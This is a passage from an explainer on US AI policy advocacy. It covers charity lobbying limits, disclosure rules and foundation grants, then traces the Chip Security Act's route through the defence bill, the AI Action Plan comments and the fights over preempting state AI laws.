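| $10 million | $650,000 | 6.5% | $162,500 |
| $17 million | $1 million | 5.9% | $250,000 |
| $50 million | $1 million | 2% | $250,000 |

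The formula suits small charities best. A group with a $500,000 budget can spend a share of it on lobbying that a court might well call substantial under the default test, and its volunteers' time doesn't count toward the limit because it costs the group nothing. The formula suits very large charities less well because Congress set the dollar amounts in 1976 and has never adjusted them for inflation. A charity that spends $50 million might be able to lobby more under the default test, if it can accept the uncertainty.

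### What counts as lobbying

Much of a director's work doesn't count against this allowance. Charities that choose 501(h) follow the definitions in eCFR's *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, part of the government's online code of regulations. Direct lobbying is a communication with legislators, their staff or certain other officials that refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. A proposal can be "specific legislation" before anyone introduces it, so giving an aide draft text for a bill counts as direct lobbying.

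The third element required for grassroots lobbying is encouraging people to act. An article that praises a bill is not lobbying unless it also encourages readers to contact Congress, for example by including the phone number of a senator's office.

The most useful exemption for think tanks is for nonpartisan analysis. A think tank may publish a study of the FRONTIER Act and conclude that Congress should pass it, as long as the study sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to make up their own minds. The think tank must not use the study to tell readers to contact legislators, and it can't send the study only to people on one side.

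The think tank can lose the exemption by later using the study in a campaign. If it mails the study to supporters and asks them to write to Congress, the costs it paid in the previous six months may count as grassroots lobbying. The think tank can avoid this by first distributing the study widely without that request.

Invited testimony does not count as lobbying if it gives technical advice in response to a written request from a committee or other government body. Testimony that a group volunteers for or against a bill is lobbying. A question from one aide, even in writing, is not a committee request, so the director in the example had to count the hours spent on new wording.

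Charities may also discuss broad problems with anyone. Even if Congress has a bill on the subject, a briefing on how AI could help someone build a biological weapon isn't lobbying unless the charity discusses the merits of a particular proposal. Another exemption lets charities defend their own existence, powers and tax status before Congress.

Most contact with federal agencies also falls outside the tax definition of lobbying, because agencies are not legislatures. A charity could spend its whole budget trying to persuade the Commerce Department to change its export controls, or CAISI to publish its test results. This matters in AI policy because much of it comes from the executive branch. But asking an agency to support a bill is lobbying, and so is writing a budget for the agency to submit to Congress.

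### 501(c)(4) groups and linked pairs

A 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organisation may lobby without a dollar limit, and may do nothing else, provided the lobbying serves its purpose. It may also support candidates, as long as this isn't its primary activity.

Nobody is sure how to measure "primary". According to the Joint Committee on Taxation, a group might spend up to half its money on open campaigning and argue that the rest, including advertisements about issues that divide the candidates, is social welfare. The IRS proposed clearer rules in 2013, received more than 150,000 comments and dropped the proposal the next year.

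These groups do not have to identify their donors to the public. Critics call those that spend on elections "dark money" groups. According to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies and their backers gave more than $180 million before the midterms to recipients that included these groups and super PACs.

Since each status has advantages, many organisations set up both a charity and a 501(c)(4). The charity raises tax-deductible donations and does research, while the 501(c)(4) lobbies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), for example, is a 501(c)(4) with a charitable sister, the Center for Responsible Innovation (CRI). CRI's *Informing the Conversation on AI Policy* describes the two as separate legal entities that may share resources under a formal agreement, with donations to each funding only that organisation's activities.

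The law generally treats such a pair as independent even if their boards overlap. The two organisations must incorporate separately, keep separate records and finances, and pay each other fair-market prices for shared offices or services. If a CRI researcher spent a week helping ARI lobby, ARI would have to pay for that week so that tax-deductible gifts to CRI didn't subsidise the lobbying.

ARI and CRI also have to be careful with research. If ARI sent its supporters a CRI report and asked them to call their senators, the IRS could look into whether CRI had prepared the report for that purpose, and the connection between the two groups would count against them.

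### Registration and public reports

The Lobbying Disclosure Act does not cap lobbying, but it requires organisations to register and report once they pass certain thresholds. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as someone paid to lobby who makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20% of their working time for a client on lobbying activities over any three-month period. For a nonprofit's own staff, the client is the nonprofit. Lobbying activities include preparation and research intended for the contacts. Someone who works 40 hours a week reaches the 20% threshold by spending an average of eight hours a week on lobbying activities.

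A nonprofit with at least one such employee must register within 45 days if it spends, or expects to spend, more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. An outside lobbying firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter. Both figures have applied since January 2025 and will next change in January 2029, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Notices and Announcements*.

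The think tank in the earlier example would easily pass the spending threshold if it spent its full $300,000 on direct lobbying, but it would have to register only if it also had an employee who met the definition of a lobbyist. The House guidance describes a firm where one lawyer contacts officials and spends 15% of her time for a client on lobbying, while another spends 25% but contacts nobody. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm doesn't have to register for that client, however much it earns. A nonprofit that spreads its meetings across many researchers can stay unregistered in the same way.

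Building relationships with officials does not by itself make someone a lobbyist. In 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) advertised for Washington policy advisers who would build contacts across government, and it did not expect them to have to register as lobbyists.

Disclosure law covers more of the executive branch than tax law does. Its "covered officials" include everyone in the Executive Office of the President, Senate-confirmed department heads and many political appointees. A director who presses Michael Kratsios on AI policy may therefore be making a lobbying contact, even though the conversation doesn't count toward a charity's lobbying limit under tax law. A career scientist at CAISI usually isn't covered.

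Registered groups file a public report each quarter. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported spending $230,000 on lobbying from July to September 2024. The filing lists contacts with the House and the Senate, and names two lobbyists and their former government jobs, including chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar and senior counselor at the White House budget office. At that rate, spending would come to $920,000 a year, and a charity would need a budget of about $15.4 million to lobby that much under 501(h). The comparison is rough because the two laws count different things, but it shows why a group like ARI would choose to be a 501(c)(4).

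The filing is much less informative about what ARI wanted. Two of its three entries give the subject as "issues related to the responsible governance of artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies". The third mentions AI in the 2025 appropriations bills that fund the Commerce Department. Under House guidance, filers should describe specific issues clearly enough for a reader to understand them from the report alone. ARI's wording arguably falls short of this, but the guidance doesn't have the force of law.

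Even a careful lobbying report leaves out a lot. Lobbyists don't have to name the members or aides they met, or say whether they supported or opposed a bill. They must name a funder only if it both gives more than $5,000 in a quarter towards the lobbying and helps to plan, supervise or control it. Spending totals of $5,000 or more are rounded to the nearest $10,000, and under the standard method they exclude state lobbying and advertisements urging the public to contact Congress. Charities may instead report the totals they calculate under tax law, which include both, so two groups' figures may not be comparable.

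### Grants from private foundations

Private foundations, the charities through which wealthy families and companies often give, face the strictest rules. A foundation that spends any money on lobbying owes a 20% tax on that amount, and another 100% if it fails to correct the mistake in time. A grant earmarked for lobbying triggers the same tax, so a foundation cannot pay a think tank to lobby for a particular bill in Congress without owing it.

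A foundation can still support a charity that lobbies. The IRS's *General support grants to public charities* explains that a general-support grant is not taxable if the foundation doesn't earmark it for lobbying, even if the charity later uses it for that. If a think tank that already spends $2 million a year receives a $1 million general-support grant and spends all of it on qualifying work, its 501(h) lobbying limit rises from $250,000 to $300,000, and the think tank decides how much of that to use.

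Foundations can also pay for a project that includes some lobbying. According to the IRS's *Specific project grants*, a foundation's grants for the project in a given year may not exceed the part of the budget that isn't for lobbying. If a project on AI testing costs $400,000, including $60,000 for lobbying, one foundation may give up to $340,000.

Private foundations face tighter conditions when they fund 501(c)(4) groups. According to the IRS, the grant agreement must bar the group from using the money to lobby. Individuals can give without that restriction if they forgo the tax deduction, and large donors may use other legal entities. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* records a recommended grant of $3 million over two years to ARI. If a private foundation paid it, ARI could spend the money on research and rent but not on lobbying, and could pay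 its lobbyists from other donations.

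## How does an outside proposal become federal policy?

An outside proposal becomes federal policy when someone with official power takes it up. For a law, this usually involves the seven steps below, though groups often work on several at once or have to repeat one.

| Step | What the outside group supplies | What the official gains |
|---|---|---|
| A report defines a problem | Research and a possible fix | Expertise that a small office lacks |
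| The group briefs staff | A short explanation and answers to questions | Time |
| Someone drafts model text | Bill language that an aide can edit | A quick start on a bill |
| A member agrees to sponsor it | Endorsements and possible co-sponsors | Public credit, with less political risk |
| The sponsor picks a bill to carry it | Knowledge of deadlines and likely objectors | A better chance of passing something |
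| Members negotiate amendments | Replacement wording and replies to critics | Votes, and cover for a compromise |
| An agency carries out the law | Technical advice and comments on draft rules | Workable methods and early warning of problems |

The early steps matter because congressional offices have little time. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes legislators who face a vast number of bills and competing expert testimony, with no standard way to compare them. Many policymakers and analysts have begun asking commercial language models to interpret or score AI bills, although the results vary with the model and the prompt. An aide who receives a clear report, a one-page summary and a workable draft can skip much of this work.

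Each chamber of Congress employs lawyers who turn proposals into statutory language, so an outside group's wording rarely stays intact. A law can adopt the group's idea without using any of its sentences. If a sentence does match, it may have come from a company, an agency or another group that wanted the same thing.

Advocates find a sponsor partly by reducing that person's risk. A Republican who expects to hear that a bill is bad for business can point to a conservative group's endorsement, and a Democrat can point to a union's. The best sponsor also sits on the committee that will handle the bill.

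A proposal added to the defence bill, the NDAA, has to get past more people. In the House, members file amendments with the Rules Committee, which decides which ones the full chamber may vote on. In the Senate, leaders often gather widely accepted proposals into one "manager's amendment". Negotiators then write a single text for both chambers. They generally leave out a proposal unrelated to defence if the chair of the committee responsible for its subject objects, even if both Armed Services committees support it.

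### From think-tank papers to the Chip Security Act

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers can buy them through companies in other countries. The Chip Security Act would make exporters use some method of checking that chips have not been diverted. The bill's history covers all seven steps, although the last has barely begun.

An early version of the idea appeared in *Secure, Governable Chips*, which the Center for a New American Security released with IAPS in January 2024. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers argued that export controls worked poorly on their own and had to reach so widely that they hurt American firms. They proposed adding security features to the chips. Later that year, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* focused on one such feature, a secure way to confirm a chip's location. Regulators could use it to find missing chips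 and, with further technology, might one day lock them remotely.

In December 2024, CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* presented the problem in terms that mattered to the Commerce Department by pointing out that neither exporters nor officials could reliably tell what happened to chips after a sale. In 2025, the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* added an incentive by proposing tighter controls only for less secure chips.

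Most of these groups favour a method based on a signal's travel time. As AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains, a trusted "landmark" server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. GPS would not work well because people can fake its signals and data-centre walls often block them.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a reply arrives one millisecond after the server sent its message, the chip can be no more than 100 kilometres away. A round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. The chip's owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer. Timing alone doesn't show which chip replied, so ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export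 Controls* pairs it with a check of the chip's identity. GeoComply sells location verification and stands to gain if the government requires it.

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, led the House version, which followed a week later. Six other members joined them at the start, making four from each party, according to an endorsement by FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank.

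Cotton's text contained the think tanks' central idea, and even the phrase "location verification", but let the Commerce Department choose the technique. The text then changed considerably. The table compares Cotton's text with a July 2025 redraft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), and with the version Huizenga offered for the defence bill a year later, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

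| | Cotton's bill, May 2025 | Redraft, July 2025 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main deadline for Commerce | 180 days | One year | One year, with a study due after 210 days |
| What the method must check | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip |
| Site audits and company statements | Not mentioned | Both can count | Both can count |
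| Disabling smuggled chips | Commerce must study ways to change how they work | Commerce need not require a "kill switch" | Commerce need not require a "kill switch" |
| New hardware | Not ruled out | Commerce need not require it | Commerce need not require it |
| Waiver | None | If foreign chips undermine the law's aims | If the rules unduly burden US competitiveness and meet two other tests |

The requirement to track chips survived, but the more forceful related ideas did not. IAPS had imagined regulators locking chips remotely, and Cotton's bill directed Commerce to study something similar. By the end of August 2025, the House text had dropped that study. The 2026 amendment also ties the main requirement to the recommendations in Commerce's own study, so cautious recommendations could produce a weak rule.

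### Objections to the bill

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview with MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine, so the claim rests on Foster's word.

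Some evidence indirectly supports Foster. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) notes that in December 2025 Nvidia announced a tool that lets customers monitor chips across their data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. Monitoring a cooperative customer's chips is also easier than catching someone who is trying to hide them.

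Critics also feared that tracking would give hackers or the government a secret way into the chips. The CAIS Action Fund, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, answers that the chip's owner would control the software, that it could be installed through an ordinary update, and that it would show a chip's location only to within about 50 miles. The bill only bars Commerce from reading it as an instruction to require kill switches, so the group overstates its effect by arguing that it "prohibits" them.

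Some companies worried about losing foreign customers. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a joint letter from June 2026 in which other companies disagreed. Supporters argue that officials could approve sales to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia more readily if they could tell whether the chips stayed there. The letter gave members of Congress evidence that the industry was divided, which a think tank could not have provided. The Chinese government also objected, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, but few members would count that against the bill.

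Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, makes the opposite complaint, that the bill became too weak. Rehman points out that a company could move smuggled chips before a "periodic" audit unless inspectors came unannounced. Rehman has no legal background, but the point is sound, and Commerce could address this by requiring surprise visits in its rules. Rehman also assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the semiconductor association, lengthened the deadlines. The association's March 2026 letter came too late to explain that change, because the deadline had already doubled by July 2025, but private lobbying might explain it.

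### The route through the defence bill

Huizenga first tried to attach the proposal to the defence bill for fiscal year 2026. The August 2025 draft, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), was unfinished. One clause would have required exporters to supply information for a record, and a drafter had added in brackets, "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" Another clause had two question marks in place of a deadline. A group with a lawyer on staff can help a congressional office at this stage.

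That attempt failed, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the separate bill in March 2026. Three weeks before the vote, FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) gave members a short argument for the bill under the heading "Bottom Line Up Front". Then prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro, a computer maker, for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) says the case gave the bill new urgency.

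The committee approved the bill on 26 March. Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote, but the *Chip Security Act* page on wtfvote.us, which copies the House's record of the bill, lists a recorded vote of 42 to 0. The *Washington Examiner*, a conservative news outlet, then ran an opinion article, *Pass the Chip Security Act*, urging the rest of Congress to approve the bill.

In June, Huizenga offered his amendment to the next defence bill. By mid-July, Senate leaders were expected to include the Chip Security Act and two related bills in their manager's amendment, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Tech* (2026). The related bills are the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

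Cotton's bill went to the Senate Banking Committee because that committee handles export controls. Its chair, Tim Scott, was the last person who had to agree. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott consented on 3 December 2026, nineteen months after Cotton introduced the bill.

Five days later, a senior House Republican released the final defence bill. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that it runs to more than 4,000 pages and includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. They add that all three chip measures gained momentum after revelations about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made lawmakers look harder at China's access to American chips. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for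 Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also contains a water-projects law and a forestry law, so few members will base their vote on chip tracking. As of 8 December, the House had not voted on the bill.

If the bill becomes law, the debate will move to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. IAPS has already prepared for this with *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, in which Avellar and Grunewald (2026) set out steps for the bureau and consider whether its own staff, exporters or accredited auditors should do the checking. They cover only methods that could be ready in about a year, which is also the deadline in Huizenga's amendment. The amendment also told Commerce to consult "research organizations with relevant expertise", which would give think tanks a formal role in writing the rules.

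IAPS and CNAS published the idea before Cotton introduced his bill, and the bill uses the same central concept, but this doesn't show where his staff found it. Cotton and his co-sponsors already wanted to keep American chips out of China, and smuggling cases gave them a reason to act without any think tank. Still, IAPS and CNAS had worked out a solution before Congress asked for one, so it is plausible that their papers influenced the choice of remedy.

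The evidence that industry influenced the wording is more direct. On the day of the committee vote, Huizenga said the bill had benefited from "the administration's technical assistance and industry feedback" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). He did not say which changes came from whom, and others besides companies might want a longer deadline or fear a kill switch.

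### Other channels of influence

Groups also try to influence policy in ways that don't require a sponsor. When an agency writes a binding rule, it usually has to publish a draft, accept comments and respond to the significant ones. A court may strike down the rule if the agency ignored a serious objection, so officials have some reason to address a detailed technical comment. Export controls are largely exempt from this procedure, which is why it matters that Huizenga's amendment separately ordered Commerce to consult the public. A request for information gives commenters less power, since officials are only collecting ideas and don't have to respond.

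Testimony gives members something to quote later, but committee leaders choose the witnesses and often know roughly what each one will say. A hearing may therefore be better evidence of which experts the chair already trusts than of who persuaded the chair.

Private analysis can be more useful to an official because it is written to answer the official's own question. It also lets the official get help without admitting uncertainty in public. GovAI's US team writes such analysis on request, and RAND, a large research organisation, advised the Biden administration as it prepared its 2023 executive order on AI. The drawback is that outsiders cannot check the advice or compare it with the resulting policy.

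A member of Congress can see from a coalition letter who will be pleased or annoyed by a vote. The letter's value depends on who signs it. A letter from ten AI safety groups asking for AI safety rules will surprise nobody, but chip companies changed the argument when they asked for chip tracking. A large organisation can also write alone. On 6 October 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the chair and senior minority member of each Armed Services committee, the four people who lead negotiations on the bill.

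Polls, such as those the AI Policy Institute draws on, can reassure members of Congress that voters will not punish them for supporting a proposal. But many people have never thought about policies such as licensing frontier models, so their answers can depend heavily on the wording of the question. Even when a poll shows that a policy sounds attractive, it may not show whether anyone would base their vote on it.

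Live demonstrations like CivAI's suit officials who have read about a risk but never seen it. After hearing a machine convincingly fake a familiar voice, they don't need a briefing paper to accept that it's possible. But the presenter chooses the conditions, and a demonstration can't show how often criminals do the same thing or which law would stop them.

Advertising is the most expensive of these channels and carries the least detail. A group can use it to draw attention to an issue in a member's home state, or to prompt calls to the member's office shortly before a vote. When a charity runs ads prompting calls about a bill, the spending counts against its small allowance for grassroots lobbying.

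### The public comments on the AI Action Plan

The executive branch can adopt an outside proposal without a sponsor or a vote in Congress. On 6 February 2025, the White House science office, OSTP, published a request for information on what an AI Action Plan should contain. Comments were due by 15 March, and OSTP received more than 10,000. The White House released the plan on 23 July. It consists of recommendations to federal agencies, so it does not bind companies by itself.

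The Future of Life Institute asked for a moratorium on developing AI systems that could escape human control, and for mandatory "off-switches". The plan contains neither. Its closest provision is a research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The programme addresses the technical problem but leaves developers free to keep building.

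OpenAI, a company with a very different outlook, got more of what it wanted, but not everything. It wanted the federal government to shield AI developers from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation. The plan overrides no state law, but agencies are to consider a state's AI rules when they award certain federal funds, and to limit the funding if those rules would make it less effective. OpenAI also asked for freedom to train models on copyrighted material, and the plan makes no recommendation on that.

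Anthropic urged the government to preserve the AI Safety Institute and its ability to test models for national-security risks. The plan has the institute, by then called CAISI, evaluate frontier models for such risks in partnership with their developers. This is the closest match of the three. But OpenAI had also suggested reshaping the institute into a point of contact for AI companies, so several commenters could claim some credit for its survival.

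The failed requests are easier to interpret than the successful ones because they show that asking was not enough. Even OpenAI, which had better access to the White House than most commenters, did not get everything it asked for. A match between a request and the plan shows only that a group asked for something before the government did it. The plan does not credit individual comments, and officials would probably have written much of the deregulatory material even if nobody had replied, since President Trump had already signed an order in January 2025 to remove barriers to American AI leadership.

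The plan also recommended exploring location verification for advanced AI chips. Its drafters could have found the idea in a public comment, in the CNAS and IAPS papers, or in Cotton's bill, introduced eleven weeks earlier. When the House committee approved the Chip Security Act the following March, Huizenga and John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House select committee on China, cited the plan in support. Whatever its source, the recommendation allowed Republicans to present new requirements for chip companies as the president's own policy.

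## What did outside groups achieve in the fight over state AI laws?

Many outside groups worked to keep preemption of state AI laws out of federal legislation. Outside groups had a different aim on chip tracking, which they helped get into a defence bill. Since spring 2025, supporters of preemption have pursued it through a budget bill, a defence bill, an executive order and a bipartisan bill on frontier AI. By early December 2026, Congress had not overridden the states' AI laws.

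State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade association, cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI and automated decision-making. Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025) calls the moratorium "sweeping". The bill included no federal rules to replace the state ones. The consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200 state laws that the moratorium would have blocked, from bans on deepfakes to rules for self-driving vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

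Supporters put the moratorium in a budget bill because such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, not 60 votes. But the Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that don't mainly concern federal money. To get around this, Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, made the moratorium a condition of broadband funding. By the end, it applied only to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new money for AI infrastructure and broadband (The Markup, *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill*, 2025).

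Opposition to the moratorium was unusually broad. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) lists more than 100 groups working for consumers and children, as well as unions, religious organisations and conservative commentators. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* reports objections from 40 attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led the governors' letter, according to WPLN, a Nashville public radio station. Parents whose children had died because of online harms also appealed to Congress.

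The moratorium threatened a law in Tennessee, the home state of Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn. Tennessee was the first state to protect musicians from unauthorised AI copies of their voices (Gundani, 2025). Blackburn and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on child sexual abuse material, the use of people's likenesses without consent, and deceptive practices, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*. On the night of 30 June, Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in proposing to remove the whole provision. Early the next morning, the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

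That margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz voted with the majority after the deal collapsed, and the one dissenter, Thom Tillis, voted against every amendment on principle, according to Mowshowitz's *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* (2025). Digital Liberty's *The Senate misses its moment on AI*, which supports preemption, describes the vote as an agreement to drop the issue for the sake of the larger bill. But Republicans held only 53 seats, so opponents needed just four of them to remove the moratorium if every Democrat joined.

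### The attempt in the defence bill

Late in 2025, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, and other Republicans tried to add a ban on state AI laws to the defence bill, with President Trump's support. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, organised a letter opposing the ban, which it announced in *250+ Orgs to Congress*. The signatories included Mozilla, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Friends of the Earth and the Children's Advocacy Institute. They argued that the ban would eliminate even uncontroversial safeguards, such as rules against chatbot fraud. They also said it would leave people exposed to harms ranging from unfair rents to AI help with biological weapons.

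Republican leaders dropped the ban on state AI laws in early December. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that some Republicans had wanted a compromise that let states protect children and prevent fraud. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* describes an opposing coalition of child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, Senator Bernie Sanders and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. They all opposed a blanket ban without strong federal rules, though they agreed on little else.

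### Did Encode block a moratorium twice?

In its advert for a director of federal affairs, Encode lists "twice blocking" a blanket moratorium among the policy wins it "helped shape". But hundreds of others were also on the winning side both times.

The senators closest to the July vote gave other explanations for the result. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out, and blamed "outside interests", according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. His remark seems to offer little support for Encode's claim, because the opponents he named included China, California's governor and a teachers' union leader. He did not mention the Republican governors, but Blackburn did, saying that no compromise had been found "that would protect our governors, our state legislators, our attorney generals", as quoted in *Ted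 Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*.

Several other groups claimed some of the credit. Mowshowitz relays a claim that Bannon's *War Room* programme helped persuade Blackburn to leave the deal. The Consumer Federation of America credits a "massive coalition" in its *CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate* (2025) and says its own members called their senators. Mowshowitz, who worries mainly about catastrophic risk, thought the decisive opposition had "essentially nothing to do with" those worries.

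Procedure also hurt the moratorium. To comply with the Byrd Rule, Cruz linked it to broadband money, which probably gave some senators a reason to object that had little to do with AI. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also points to the need to fit the proposal to the budget rules.

Republican votes decided the outcome in July, and Republican governors were well placed to influence them. The vote would probably have gone the same way without Encode, but it might not have without the governors. Nonprofits could have helped indirectly by showing state officials which laws they stood to lose, but Encode's advert does not name any official the group persuaded.

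The coalition has a better claim to credit for the December result, because its members had already worked together once and a defence bill needs votes from both parties. But Encode would share any credit with more than 250 organisations and the Republicans who objected.

### The executive order and the White House framework

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied within days that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. The order didn't cancel any state laws, and the task force still has to persuade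 a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law.

In its March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said the framework underscored the urgency of American leadership in AI. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement saying that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC answered that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

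States can weaken their own AI laws even if advocates win every vote in Congress. In Colorado, the administration may have got some of what it wanted without winning in court. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued, but the legislature replaced the law before any court ruled. Governor Jared Polis signed the new version on 14 May 2026. It relies mainly on notices, and EPIC says it removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have been the legislators' main reason for replacing the original act, since they had already amended it.

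### Advocacy in the state capitals

Encode also promoted new state laws. It says it helped pass California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In 2026 it took similar proposals to Republican-led states, alongside the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit led by Nick Beckstead, who previously worked at Open Philanthropy.

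Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) uses public records to follow the two groups through three states:

- In Nebraska, they hired lobbyists from the same law firm within days of each other in early January. They had spent nearly $50,000 by mid-March, not counting staff time. A Republican introduced the bill they supported on 15 January.
- In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, who introduced a similar bill days later. A charity could not legally have made that gift. Encode also commissioned a poll that found broad support, then used it in mass text messages urging voters to press their representatives.
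- In Tennessee, the groups registered lobbyists before two Republicans introduced a comparable bill. They also run a campaign called Tennesseans for AI Safety.

The *Examiner* treats the sequence of events as a sign that left-leaning groups were driving the bills. The timing is weak evidence, because all three legislatures begin their sessions in January, when lobbyists normally register and members introduce bills. The close resemblance between the bills is stronger evidence. The Secure AI Project says that officials often approach it, but the groups could still have supplied the ideas after being approached. Whoever supplied them, a Republican legislator defending a Republican bill can probably do more to turn Republican senators against preemption than a nonprofit director can.

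Industry groups lobby in the states too. CCIA opposed Connecticut's broad AI bill at a hearing in March 2026 and in May asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment". Lamont signed the bill. The industry had more success in 2025. Pluribus News' *Industry, federal pushback foiling state AI regulation efforts* (2025) found that companies and the federal government were increasingly thwarting state lawmakers.

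### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan, who later sponsored the FRONTIER Act, and two more members from each party released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act for public comment. The draft combined preemption of state AI laws with substantial federal rules.

The draft would require AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. Developers would also have to report serious incidents and submit to audits by firms licensed by CAISI, the government's testing centre. CAISI would get $100 million a year, ten times its current allocation, and the power to write binding rules.

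In exchange, the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, this would displace a California law that requires summaries of training data, as well as part of the state's law on watermarking. The draft would also "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

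Days earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation had started running ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, former congressman Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling. The Alliance for Secure AI, another AI safety group, supported the audits but opposed preemption.

On 18 June more than 130 organisations, including the service workers' union SEIU and Public Citizen, asked congressional leaders to reject the draft (Demand Progress, *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, 2026). The presidents of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union gave the draft a "hard no".

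The draft didn't satisfy the other side either. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) quotes NetChoice's policy director, who feared the audits would put trade secrets at risk. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter".

### The case for one national standard

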